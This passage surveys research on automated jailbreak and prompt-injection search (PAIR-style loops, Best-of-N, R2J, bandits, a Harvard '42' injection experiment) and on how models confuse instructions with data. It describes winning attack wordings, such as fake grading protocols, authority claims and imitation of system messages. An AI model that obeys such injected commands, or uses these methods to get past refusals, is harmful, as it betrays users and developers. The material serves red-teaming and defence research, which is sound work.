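PAIR and TAP look for jailbreaks, but the same kind of loop can help developers defend an application against prompt injection. Suppose a researcher reports an injection and the developer blocks it, perhaps by adding a warning to the system prompt. The developer then needs to know whether a reworded version would still work. In *Automated Variant Analysis for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Salem, Paverd and Köpf (2023) present Maatphor, a tool they built to find out. They compare reworded injections to malware that has been altered slightly to get past antivirus software.

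Maatphor starts from a known injection and a description of what it is meant to achieve. GPT-3.5 writes a variant, and the program hides it in a web page, at several places in turn. An agent, also running on GPT-3.5, then summarises the page or answers a question about it. The program tests each variant five times and gives the best ones, with their scores, to the model that writes the next variant.

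One harmless goal was to make the agent summarise a page about ancient Egypt in the style of a pirate. No list of words can reliably identify pirate speech, so Salem and colleagues collected 19 summaries in that style and 19 ordinary ones. An embedding model turned each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts similar in meaning or style. They scored a new summary by the share of its nearest neighbours that were pirate summaries. The seed never worked, but the best variant scored 68%, and they counted four successes out of five by hand.

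On all three goals tested, Maatphor started from a seed that had failed every time and, within 40 attempts, found a variant that scored at least 60%, or three successes in five trials. If 40 variants each worked 30% of the time, at least one would almost certainly succeed three times out of five by luck, so a developer should test the best variants again before trusting their scores. Feedback did help, though, as Maatphor produced more effective variants on every goal when it was given its earlier scores.

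Maatphor's results also depended on how Salem and colleagues described the goal. For one task, their first handwritten description did not work, but a slightly different one led to variants that succeeded every time. A developer who gets no successful variants might therefore have a good fix or just a badly described goal. The experiments don't help to tell these apart, because Salem and colleagues used seed injections that had failed on this agent from the start. They did not take a working injection, fix the weakness and check whether the fix held.

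### The target supplies its own rewordings

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) used the target model itself to rewrite forbidden questions, instead of a separate attacker model. He asked the target to put a question in milder language, then sent it the result in a new conversation. He hypothesized that a model's refusals depend on how a text is expressed, and that the same model can therefore produce wordings it would accept. The program makes five neutral rewordings of the question and has the target soften each one up to five times, for at most 25 attempts.

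He compared this with PAIR, with hand-written jailbreaks and with the plain question asked 25 times. The set of 390 questions covered 13 subjects:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rewrites the question | 81.0% | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| PAIR | 72.8% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 51.3% | 35.4% | 45.6% |
| Plain question, repeated | 34.4% | 46.9% | 55.9% |

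The last row is high because many of the questions are mild. Questions about political lobbying, for example, needed no jailbreak. On questions about illegal activity, GPT-3.5 never answered the plain question, while self-rewriting succeeded 60% of the time and PAIR 27%. The hand-written jailbreaks did worse than the plain question on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. People had written many of them for GPT-3.5, but even there their success rate fell from 77% on the March 2023 version to 51% on the November version. Self-rewriting stayed above 80% on both, as one would expect of a method that makes new wordings for each target.

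Takemoto tested his hypothesis by having GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rewrite questions for each other. The success rate fell from 81.0% to 65.1% on GPT-3.5 and from 83.3% to 67.1% on Gemini Pro. A target seems to have some advantage in finding wordings that it will accept, since a difference in the two models' writing ability alone would not lower both rates. Most of the successes did not depend on this advantage.

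Takemoto reports an average of about four attempts per success, but each attempt queries the target twice, first to reword the question and then to get an answer. Softening a question repeatedly also tends to change its meaning. Adding starting versions helped more than adding rounds, and Chao and colleagues found much the same with PAIR.

### Evolutionary search and the value of variety

An evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates, combines or alters the best ones and drops the rest. *AutoDAN* (2023), which shares its name with a gradient method from another paper published the same month, uses this approach to find jailbreaks. It starts from a hand-written jailbreak and has a language model produce a pool of variants. Like GCG, it scores them by how likely the target is to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. It then swaps sentences between high-scoring candidates and has the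 language model rephrase some of the results. The candidates stay fairly readable because they are made of readable parts, but the search needs the target's output probabilities, so it can't run directly on a model that returns only text.

Evolutionary search tends to fill the pool with variants of whichever candidate did well early on. The attacker models in PAIR also tend to produce little variety. They use three styles of persuasion, but on Vicuna, role-play conversations produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks. This lack of variety is a problem mainly for developers, as it was with the questions from Perez and colleagues' trained attacker model.

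*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) therefore made variety part of the search. It arranges candidates in a grid, with the type of harm along one side and the style of attack along the other. For the number 42, one side might list settings such as a quiz, a story or a shopping list, and the other might list tones of voice. Each cell holds the best candidate so far. The program takes a candidate from the grid, has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell, and sends the result to the target. A judge compares the target's reply with its reply to the cell's current candidate, and the program keeps the better candidate in the cell.

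A polite story competes only with other polite stories, so a very successful quiz question can't displace it. A mediocre candidate in one cell can also be a good starting point for another. The paper reports hundreds of successful candidates, success rates above 90% on the models tested, and that models became safer after training on the results. However, the grid guarantees variety only in the respects its designers thought of. Two candidates in different cells may exploit the same weakness, and the search may never find a weakness that fits none of the categories.

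### Best-of-N and the number of attempts

The searches above choose their candidates with some care, whereas *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024) tested random changes to the text of a request, such as shuffled letters and stray capitals. Its program sends altered versions until the judge marks a response as a success. It has no attacker model and does not use failed attempts to choose later ones. With up to 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The random changes mattered, since sending the same request repeatedly was much less effective.

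The success rate rose in a regular way with the number of attempts. If S is the share of requests that succeed within N attempts, the results roughly followed a power law:

−ln S = a · N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the target. To see how the law behaves, take the invented values a = 3 and b = 0.3. Ten times as many attempts then cut −ln S in half, which is the same as taking the square root of S:

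| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 22% | 47% | 69% | 83% |

A developer who reports that an attack succeeds 5% of the time and an attacker who reports 83% could both be right about the same model if their query budgets differ. A success rate is therefore of little use for judging either the attack or the target unless the budget is also reported. Comparing two attacks requires more than one budget, because the attack with the lower success rate at ten attempts can have the higher rate at a thousand if its b is larger.

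The formula for repeated independent attempts would give 99% after 100 tries, compared with 47% in the table, probably because requests differ in difficulty and the formula does not hold for an average over many of them. With the same invented constants, getting from 83% to 95% would take almost 800,000 attempts.

If the law held indefinitely beyond the range tested, every request would eventually succeed, but it may not hold, and some requests may have no chance at all. In practice, few providers would ignore thousands of scrambled copies of one harmful request. Best-of-N is most useful as a baseline for other searches, and it is harder to beat than repeating the plain request.

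### Training the rewriter

PAIR's attacker model starts from scratch with each new goal. If it finds that a target complies with requests set in bingo scenes, it can't use that finding in later conversations. *Rewrite to Jailbreak* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced R2J, a method that retains such lessons by training the attacker model on its successes.

In each round, the attacker model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, rewrites a set of harmful requests. The target replies, and GPT-3.5 scores each result for harmfulness and for how closely the new wording matches the original request. Without the second score, the attacker model could do well by drifting to a different question. The program then selects the best rewrites and trains the attacker model to produce them. If I is an original request and C one of its selected rewrites, training maximises

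Σ log P(C | I)

where P is the probability that the attacker model gives to the rewrite. The improved model writes the candidates for the next round.

R2J succeeded on 86.5% of 520 requests to GPT-3.5 and 75.4% of those to Llama 2. Huang and colleagues report a lead of over 20% on both models, but on GPT-3.5 an older method, ArtPrompt, succeeded slightly more often, at 87.1%. R2J led there only on the harmfulness score, 4.20 out of 5 to 3.69. On Llama 2, R2J did lead by more than 20 percentage points in success rate, as the runner-up, which the paper calls AutoDAN, reached 52.7%.

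These success rates come from checking responses against a list of key phrases, a method that Nguyen and colleagues found unreliable. PAIR's success rate on Llama 2 suggests how much the set-up matters. It is 4% in the paper by Chao and colleagues, 0% in the one by Mehrotra and colleagues, and 25.4% here.

A trained attacker model can attack a new target without further training. The one trained against Llama 2 succeeded on 84.6% of requests to GPT-4o, with an average of 12.5 queries, not counting the queries to Llama 2 during training. This suits someone who can practise freely on an open model but has only a few tries at a closed one.

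The rewrites also helped with defence. Huang and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 with little safety training and trained it to refuse harmful requests. On three other sets of requests, the average attack success rate fell from 60.2% to 18.4% after training on the original requests, and to 12.1% after training on R2J's rewrites.

### Choosing combinations with a bandit

Another way to keep what a search learns is to leave the attacker model unchanged and train a small program to choose its instructions. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this, building on an earlier system called WildTeaming. WildTeaming has about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics, mined from the internet. It picks a request and a few tactics at random and tells an attacker model to combine them. The results are varied, but the system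 never learns which combinations work. Choosing one request and two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible combinations, too many to try them all.

Zymet and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Each combination corresponds to a machine. A combination can't be reused once it has succeeded, so the program has to learn what successful combinations have in common.

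In each trial, the program draws 500 random combinations and turns their texts into short lists of numbers, with similar texts close together. A tiny neural network, with about 2,200 weights when there is one tactic per request, predicts a reward μ for each combination and an uncertainty σ. The program draws a score for each from a normal distribution,

score ~ N(μ, σ²)

and gives the highest-scoring combination to the attacker model. A combination that looks good usually wins, but one that the network knows little about has a large σ and sometimes draws a high score. The attacker model writes the request, the target replies, a judge decides, and the network updates its predictions.

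Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per target with random choice and with two versions of the bandit, one that explored widely and one that concentrated on what had worked:

| Target | Random choice | Exploring bandit | Concentrating bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

These are success rates per trial, so the bandit's advantage does not come from extra attempts, but its successes are less varied. On Llama 3, random choice had 876 successes from 864 different requests, while the concentrating bandit had 4,500 successes from 1,052. The exploring bandit had 1,552 successes from 1,321 requests, and its successful attacks were about as different from one another as the random ones. A developer who wants broad training data might prefer the exploring bandit despite its lower success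 rate.

Part of what the bandit learned was specific to its target model. After training on Mistral 7B, the concentrating version succeeded in 25.4% of trials on Llama 3 without further training, nearly three times the rate for random choice but well below the 45.0% it reached after training on Llama 3.

Zymet and colleagues also compare their method with others on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. On Llama 3 it succeeded on 93.4% of them, compared with 24.4% for both TAP and Rainbow Teaming and 21.5% for PAIR. They allowed their method 150 attempts per request and took the other scores from an earlier paper, without giving the number of attempts behind each. They also left out random choice, which had succeeded in 8.8% of trials on the same target. If every HarmBench request had that chance per attempt, 150 attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The real figure would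 be lower because the requests are surely not all equally easy, but without that figure we can't tell how much of the 93.4% is due to the bandit.

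## 2025: a model writes 700 commands and a learner ranks them

Three students, Ely Hahami, Lavik Jain and Emira Ibrahimović, ran a small experiment for Boaz Barak's AI safety class at Harvard. It applies the same idea as Zymet and colleagues' bandit to a fixed list of commands. The learner has only one number to estimate for each command, while Zymet and colleagues' bandit needs a neural network to compare trillions of combinations. Barak's course page, *CS 2881R* (2025), lists the session for September 18, 2025.

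### Seven hundred ways to ask for 42

The students borrowed their set-up from *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper that Barak co-wrote. The user tells the target model to answer a question and ignore everything between two tags. The attacker, who controls only the text between the tags, uses a prompt injection there to tell the model to output "42" instead.

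A program can check the replies, and the only unclear cases are questions whose correct answer is 42. But the set-up gives the target more help than it would usually get, because someone who asks an agent to summarise a web page can't tell it to ignore the page.

Plain orders to output 42 did not work, according to Cakar, another student, who wrote a summary of the class. Hahami, Jain and Ibrahimović therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 700 commands in ten categories:

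- direct overrides of the earlier instructions
- grading rules
- promises of a reward
- orders from a higher authority
- logical paradoxes
- emotional appeals
- instructions about how to treat instructions
- claims that others had already complied
- role-play
- technical tricks

The students wanted variety partly so that they could see which kinds of appeal the target was most likely to obey.

The questions came from three public sets: SimpleQA (short factual questions that are hard for models), MATH (competition mathematics) and TriviaQA (general trivia). In each trial, the program picked a command and a question, combined them into one prompt and sent it to the target, a small OpenAI model that the students call "GPT-4.0-mini" (presumably GPT-4o mini). The reward was 1 if the target responded with 42 and 0 if it answered the question. The program learned a separate ranking for each set.

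Claude wrote the whole list of commands before the first trial, unlike the attacker models in PAIR and TAP, and the learner only had to find out which ones worked and rank them. Cakar credits reinforcement learning with discovering complex wordings that people might not think of, although Claude had already written them.

### How a bandit divides its trials

The simplest way to rank 700 commands is to try each one equally often. At 100 trials each, this takes 70,000 queries, many of them on commands that have already failed dozens of times. A multi-armed bandit algorithm is designed to use fewer queries on those commands. Each command is called an "arm", by analogy with a slot machine.

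For each command, the program records the number of trials so far, n, and the share of them in which the target obeyed, m. It uses m to estimate the command's chance of success, but m is unreliable while n is small. If the program always picked the command with the highest m, it might never retry the best command after a failed first trial. Picking at random would keep improving the estimates for every command without using them to choose.

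The students do not name the rule their program used to balance the two. A standard one is UCB1, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) credits to a 2002 paper by Auer and colleagues. It picks the command with the highest

score = m + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of trials so far and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It halves when a command has had four times as many trials, but it also grows slowly with t, so the program eventually returns even to commands with poor records.

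Suppose that there are three commands and the program has run 20 trials:

| Command | Trials | Obeyed | m | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.47 |

C has the worst record but the highest score, because four trials are weak evidence. The program tries C, and the target answers the question instead of outputting 42. After 21 trials, the scores are:

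| Command | Trials | Obeyed | m | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.01 | 1.34 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

C drops to last place, and the program picks A. If the target had obeyed C, C's score would have risen to 1.50 and the program would have tried it again. The program uses the scores only to choose the next command. They are not success rates and can exceed 1.

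When the list is long, UCB1 is slow to concentrate its trials on the best command. Suppose one command out of 700 works 60% of the time and the rest work 20% of the time. After 14,000 trials, UCB1 would have tried the good command roughly 57 times and each of the others about 20 times. *Red-Bandit* (2025) describes a simpler rule called epsilon-greedy, which usually picks the command with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. It concentrates its trials sooner, but it can spend a long time on a command that did well early by chance.

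Another solution is to use fewer arms. *Red-Bandit* treats whole styles of attack, such as role-play or slang, as the arms. If the students had done the same with their ten categories, 14,000 trials split evenly would have measured each category's success rate to within about two percentage points. But a category's average over 70 or so commands can hide one command that works much better than the rest.

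The commands must also differ enough for the program to detect the difference. The students reused code from the previous week's class experiment, *Optimizing Prompts with Reinforcement Learning*, in which a bandit chose the opening line of a prompt, such as one naming a famous person for the model to imitate. In a test on true-or-false questions, the reward did not seem to rise, and the top openings ended up with similar scores. The experimenters blamed the noise from drawing a new question each time. The choice of winning persona on one set of questions looks a lot like chance, since it was Jesus Christ for the smallest of three models, Thomas Edison for the middle one and Genghis Khan for the largest.

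It takes roughly 750 trials of each to distinguish an opening that succeeds 65% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. Attack commands can differ far more, and a couple of dozen trials of each will usually distinguish one that works 60% of the time from one that works 5% of the time.

### Two winning commands

The average reward rose as the trials went on. This is good evidence that the program was learning, because it picked each command before it saw the result.

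The command that won on both SimpleQA and MATH imitated an official grading protocol under which only the answer 42 would earn marks. The winner on TriviaQA told the target that it had taken on a different identity, for which 42 was the normal output. The students had included grading rules partly because they suspected that models obey text resembling their training messages.

They do not report how often either winner worked, how many trials it had or how far ahead of the runner-up it was, so the grading command might have succeeded 30% of the time or 90%. Still, it is unlikely to have won twice by luck. If all 700 commands were equally good and the two runs were independent, the winner of one run would have a 1 in 700 chance of winning the other. The different result on TriviaQA is harder to interpret because the grading command may have been a close second.

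In the second half of the experiment, the students tried the winning commands on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They used 1,000 questions from each set and compared low and high reasoning settings. A sample of that size is enough to measure a success rate to within about three percentage points, but they published only one example. When asked who was the first labour minister under Argentina's president Raúl Alfonsín, o3-mini answered 42 at the low setting and "José Carlos Romero" at the high one.

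The students conclude that more reasoning helps, but Cakar reports that across the whole experiment it did not reduce the attack success rate as much as they had hoped. He also mistakenly calls the second answer correct. The model ignored the command, but the minister was Antonio Mucci. One pair of replies could easily differ by chance. Larger studies by Zaremba and colleagues and by Wu, Xiang and colleagues (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025) find that the benefit of more reasoning depends on the attack.

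### Why the winner's score is too high

If the students had published the winners' success rates from the search, the figures would probably have been too high. Suppose that all 700 commands have the same true success rate of 20%, and that the program tries each one 20 times. A command should succeed about four times, but some will be luckier. The chance that a particular command succeeds at least ten times is

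P(10 or more out of 20) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(20 − k) ≈ 0.0026

where the sum runs from k = 10 to k = 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 20. That is about 1 in 385. With 700 commands, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0026)^700 ≈ 0.84

So the top-scoring command has an 84% chance of a measured success rate of 50% or more, even though every command really works 20% of the time. On average, its measured rate would be about 51%.

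This happens even if every trial is fair. The measured rate is a good estimate for a command chosen in advance, but choosing the highest of 700 measured rates favours commands whose trials went well by chance. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Real commands are not all equally good, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard statistical model to estimate how much. If the errors in the measurements are independent, the genuine share of the lead is

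s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true success rates and e is the typical error in a measured one, both as standard deviations. Suppose that the true rates average 20% with a spread of 10 points. With 20 trials per command, e is about 8.7 points, so the genuine share is about 0.57. A winner that shows 50% is 30 points above the average, of which about 17 points are genuine, and its true rate is probably around 37%.

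A bandit corrects some of this error by itself. It gives more trials to a command that starts well, and if the good start was luck, the measured rate falls. The error is greatest for commands with few trials. Among 700 commands that each work 20% of the time, five or six would have a perfect record after three trials. Someone choosing a winner should therefore check how many trials the highest measured rate rests on before trusting it.

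Hu and Tang also measured the effect in searches for helpful instructions. They had Qwen models, a family of open models from Alibaba, rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving maths problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on separate test items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The gap grew over the first few rounds, as the program kept using the same items to choose between versions.

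### Testing the winner again

Testing the winning command on new trials corrects for any luck that helped it win. If a command scored 50% by luck but really works 20% of the time, 100 new trials will usually give a result between 12% and 28%. Those 100 trials add little to the 14,000 needed to try 700 commands 20 times each. Trying every command 200 times would take 140,000 trials, and if all the true rates were 20%, the best command would still score about 29%.

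A tester could reasonably retest the top ten commands with 200 fresh trials each, but reporting only the best of the ten results would repeat the same error on a smaller scale. If all ten commands really worked 20% of the time, the best result would be about 24% on average. The tester can use these results to pick a finalist and then run one more test on that command alone.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported improvement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. This retesting does not help the search find better wordings. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not help either, producing final instructions no better than those found by keeping whichever version scored higher.

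*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly advises researchers who label texts with models to choose the prompt on one set of examples and measure its performance on another. In the earlier class experiment, some of the chosen openings did clearly improve scores on separate questions, even though the reward had not seemed to rise during the search.

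The fresh trials should use new questions as well as new replies, because a command may have done well only on the questions it happened to get. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used bandits to choose among 70 known jailbreaks for 15 open-weight models. The bandits learned from about 9,000 harmful requests and were tested on 1,239 others. On gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, one bandit succeeded on 49% of the new requests. A jailbreak that was among the best on average across the 15 models succeeded on 6%, so it was worth searching again for this particular model.

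Shukla and colleagues also searched for an order of the learning requests that would mislead someone who tried all 70 jailbreaks on the first 129 requests and kept the best. With the order they found, the jailbreak chosen this way succeeded on 5.1% of new requests to a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, while a bandit that learned from all the requests in the same order reached 67.2%. Testing on 129 randomly chosen requests would almost never lead to such a poor choice, so the example is little evidence of how often this happens in practice. It does show that even a large number of trials can lead to a poor choice if the requests are unrepresentative.

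Testing the Harvard experiment's two winning commands on 500 new questions from each of the three sets would take 3,000 queries to the original target. This would give usable success rates and show whether the identity command really beats the grading command on TriviaQA, if the difference is more than about six points.

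## Why a small change of wording decides whether a model obeys

The Harvard experiment's ranking of commands can't explain why the target obeyed a fake grading protocol and not a plain order. To obey a command, a model must first identify, from the text alone, which passages are instructions, who issued them and whether they apply to it. The model does this itself, without a separate program, and it learned how in training from examples that cover a small fraction of the ways people can phrase a command.

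A model can fail to recognise which requests are meant for it even when nobody is attacking. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email assistant running on Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft. Its instructions were to summarise the user's emails and never to act on requests in them. In one email, a colleague called Daniel mentioned a team-building event and asked for a reply to confirm receipt. The assistant sent the confirmation, although Daniel was writing to the user, because a request to a person looks much like a request to an assistant.

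### Authority and refusal

Rewording can change whether a model treats a passage as a command from someone it should obey, as in a prompt injection, or whether it treats a request as one to refuse, as in a jailbreak.

Suppose a web page contains a line asking for the number 42. If a model would give the number to any user who asked, its response depends only on whether it treats the line as coming from the user. If instead the developer has forbidden the number and the user asks for it, the source of the request is clear, and the response depends on whether the model recognises the wording as a request for the number.

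Fixing one decision doesn't necessarily fix the other. A model that always knew who had written each passage could still fall for a jailbreak, because the jailbreak comes from the user. But the decisions overlap when a user pretends to be the developer, since misjudging who is speaking may lead the model to comply.

### How well models separate instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues also built a test of whether models can tell instructions from data, which is text they should process without obeying. Each of its 9,160 cases combines a task with an unrelated question, called the probe. In one case, the task is to judge the mood of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", is very unlikely to appear in an analysis of the passage.

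The program runs the model once with the probe among the instructions and once with the probe in the passage. A model that separates the two should answer only in the first run. The score is

separation = (probes answered only as instructions) / (all probes answered as instructions)

If a model answers 80 of 100 probes as instructions and also answers 60 of those 80 as data, it scores 20/80, or 25%. The share it answers as instructions, here 80%, is its utility. The table gives separation scores, with utility in brackets:

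| Model | Untreated | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% (83.3%) | 95.3% (96.6%) | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% (79.2%) | 89.5% (83.2%) | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% (86.0%) | 49.8% (74.0%) | 98.4% (51.6%) |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% (84.8%) | 30.8% (86.2%) | 97.0% (69.2%) |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% (36.7%) | 92.4% (15.3%) | 95.0% (30.1%) |

The untreated scores probably make the models look worse than they are, because the test puts the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's turn, and developers train models to obey users. When the prompt told GPT-4 which block held the task and that everything else was data, its score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, though GPT-4 also wrote much of the test material, which may have helped it. The same treatment helped Llama 3 and Phi-3 much less. Fine-tuning gave every open model high separation, but Llama 3 then answered only about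 half of the probes that were instructions.

Gemma 2B had the best untreated score. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models do well because they struggle to carry out two tasks at once. The researchers expect a real solution to need new approaches, perhaps in the models' architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) tries such an architecture and uses their test.

Models also have trouble when two parties who are both entitled to give instructions disagree. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 by putting one formatting rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. The models were supposed to follow the system prompt. Given a single rule, they followed it 75% to 91% of the time. Given two conflicting rules, they followed the system prompt's at rates ranging from 9.6% for a small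 Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. All six tended to write in lower case rather than capitals, whichever party had asked for lower case.

Clearer wording made GPT-4o follow the system prompt's rule more often. On the simple version of the test, the rate rose from 47% to 71% when Geng and colleagues labelled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated in the system prompt which one took priority. It rose to 75% when they put that statement in the user's message instead. GPT-4o responded to what the statement said, and putting it in the more authoritative part of the prompt did not make it more effective.

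### Training a hierarchy

OpenAI had already tried to train models to respect the difference. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranked the sources of text by privilege. The system prompt comes first, then the user, then the model's own earlier outputs, and finally anything a tool returns, such as a web page. Eric Wallace, the lead researcher, had also led the 2019 work on universal triggers.

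A model should still follow some instructions from those below the developer. A customer may reasonably tell a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish, because this does not conflict with selling cars. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. An order to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned, and the model should ignore it if possible and otherwise refuse.

They made separate training data for the two cases:

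- For aligned instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish and split it into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request.
- For misaligned instructions, they added a conflicting command at a lower level and trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the command.

An attacker model was trained by reinforcement learning to write injections for web pages, with a reward for confusing the target model. One wording it found was a polite request to include a link to a certain website. For simplicity, every instruction in a web page counted as misaligned.

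They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained without the data. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had left out of training, including jailbreaks. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. Describing the hierarchy in a system prompt, without the training, was much less effective. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to five levels.

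These gains don't show what the model learned. Every malicious instruction in the training data comes from a low-ranking source, so a model can do well by tracking the source of each instruction or just by recognizing what attacks look like. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which of these a model does. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built to Wallace and colleagues' design and gave it system prompts that limited what it could answer. They then added a sentence lifting the limits, either in the user's message or in the system prompt. Developers may lift their own limits, so a model that tracked the source should refuse far more often when the sentence came from the user.

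The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the user lifted the limits and 99.2% of the time when the developer did. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 74%. Some refusals are understandable, because a system prompt that sets limits and then cancels them is odd. But the training was meant to make the model's response depend more on the source of the sentence, and it made it depend less.

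### Shortcuts in place of roles

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to treat the user's text purely as data. They used about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so the model could not do well by memorising what attacks look like, but it learned other shortcuts.

One cue that affected whether a model obeyed a request was the type of task. In the training data, tasks such as grammar checking always appeared in the system prompt, and the trained model also followed requests for grammar checks from the user. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user turns, the model's responses hardly changed. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model's resistance to one set of attacks from the *Tensor Trust* game rose from 33% to 72%.

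The other shortcut was position, as the model had apparently learned to give authority to whatever came first in the prompt. In one test, it resisted every attack when its main instruction came at the start, but fewer than half when a few bland sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before that instruction. Inserting meaningless blank tokens also weakened its resistance, which suggests that the distance from the start mattered and not just the content of the extra sentences.

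More training examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues doubt that developers can find and patch every shortcut. They blame the prompt format, in which only a few special tokens reliably mark a change of speaker. They propose a stronger signal that uses the position number a model receives with each token. Leaving a large gap in these numbers between the system prompt and the user's message helped the model tell the two apart.

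### Evidence from inside the models

Tests of behaviour can't show whether a model mistakes the source of a command or recognises the source and obeys anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside four open models to find out. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a role probe, to read these numbers and estimate whose text the token belongs to. For a token t with activations h,

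userness(t) = P(user | h)

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on passages of web text, wrapping each passage in the markers for every role in turn. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only what the markers did to the activations. In ordinary conversations, users' writing differs from the text of web pages, so a probe trained on them might learn to recognise the writing instead.

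They then put real user messages inside the markers for tool output. If the model went by the markers, userness should have dropped to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88%. The estimated probability of tool output never went above 20%. The markers had some effect, but the way the text was written had a much larger one.

A further experiment linked userness to obedience. Ye and colleagues placed a fixed command, to upload a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied the text around the command, using 212 framings, some of which stated that the next passage came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command's userness was in the lowest group and 70% when it was in the highest. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by userness.

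This is the best evidence so far that a false claim about the speaker can change how the model responds to the same command. It does not prove that higher userness causes the obedience, because framings differ in many ways and a persuasive one might raise both. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern among framings that all claimed to come from the user, so the claim alone can't explain it.

The researchers also changed the style of a text while keeping its argument fixed. When the text imitated a model's own reasoning but appeared where the model should have treated it as someone else's, it got harmful requests past the model's refusals 61% of the time. After another model reworded the text to remove the resemblance, the rate fell to 10%. The probes registered the original as the model's own reasoning far more strongly than the reworded version.

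For system prompts, the probes showed the same effect of position that Wang and colleagues had found. The later a passage came, the less the model represented it as system text, regardless of its markers. Wang and colleagues tested behaviour and the probes measured internal representations, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artefact.

The four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. In an exploratory analysis, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reused role probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model to measure how much untrusted text resembled system text. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. Role confusion seems to be part of what distinguishes attacks, but much of the variation has other sources.

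*When Context Gets Root* (2026) gives the markers more weight. It argues that ordinary chat logs teach a model to obey system text, even without special training by the developer, because the assistant in those logs nearly always does so. Software that puts untrusted text under a privileged marker would therefore give that text real influence. Both accounts could be right. The markers and the style agree in normal conversations, so a model can learn to rely on both, whereas Ye and colleagues made them disagree.

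### What successful injections have in common

Some kinds of wording recur in the injections that people and programs find. They can look very different from "ignore the above", and each exploits a different weakness in how models recognise commands.

Many of these wordings resemble a system message, with the format or official tone of text that a developer or software might have produced. Examples include the fake grading protocol from the Harvard experiment and the claims of authority that worked well in *LongPIBench*. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a user's message posed as a system note, and GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed a password in response until they trained it on the hierarchy. If models infer who is speaking largely from style, an attacker who can copy the style doesn't need access to the system prompt.

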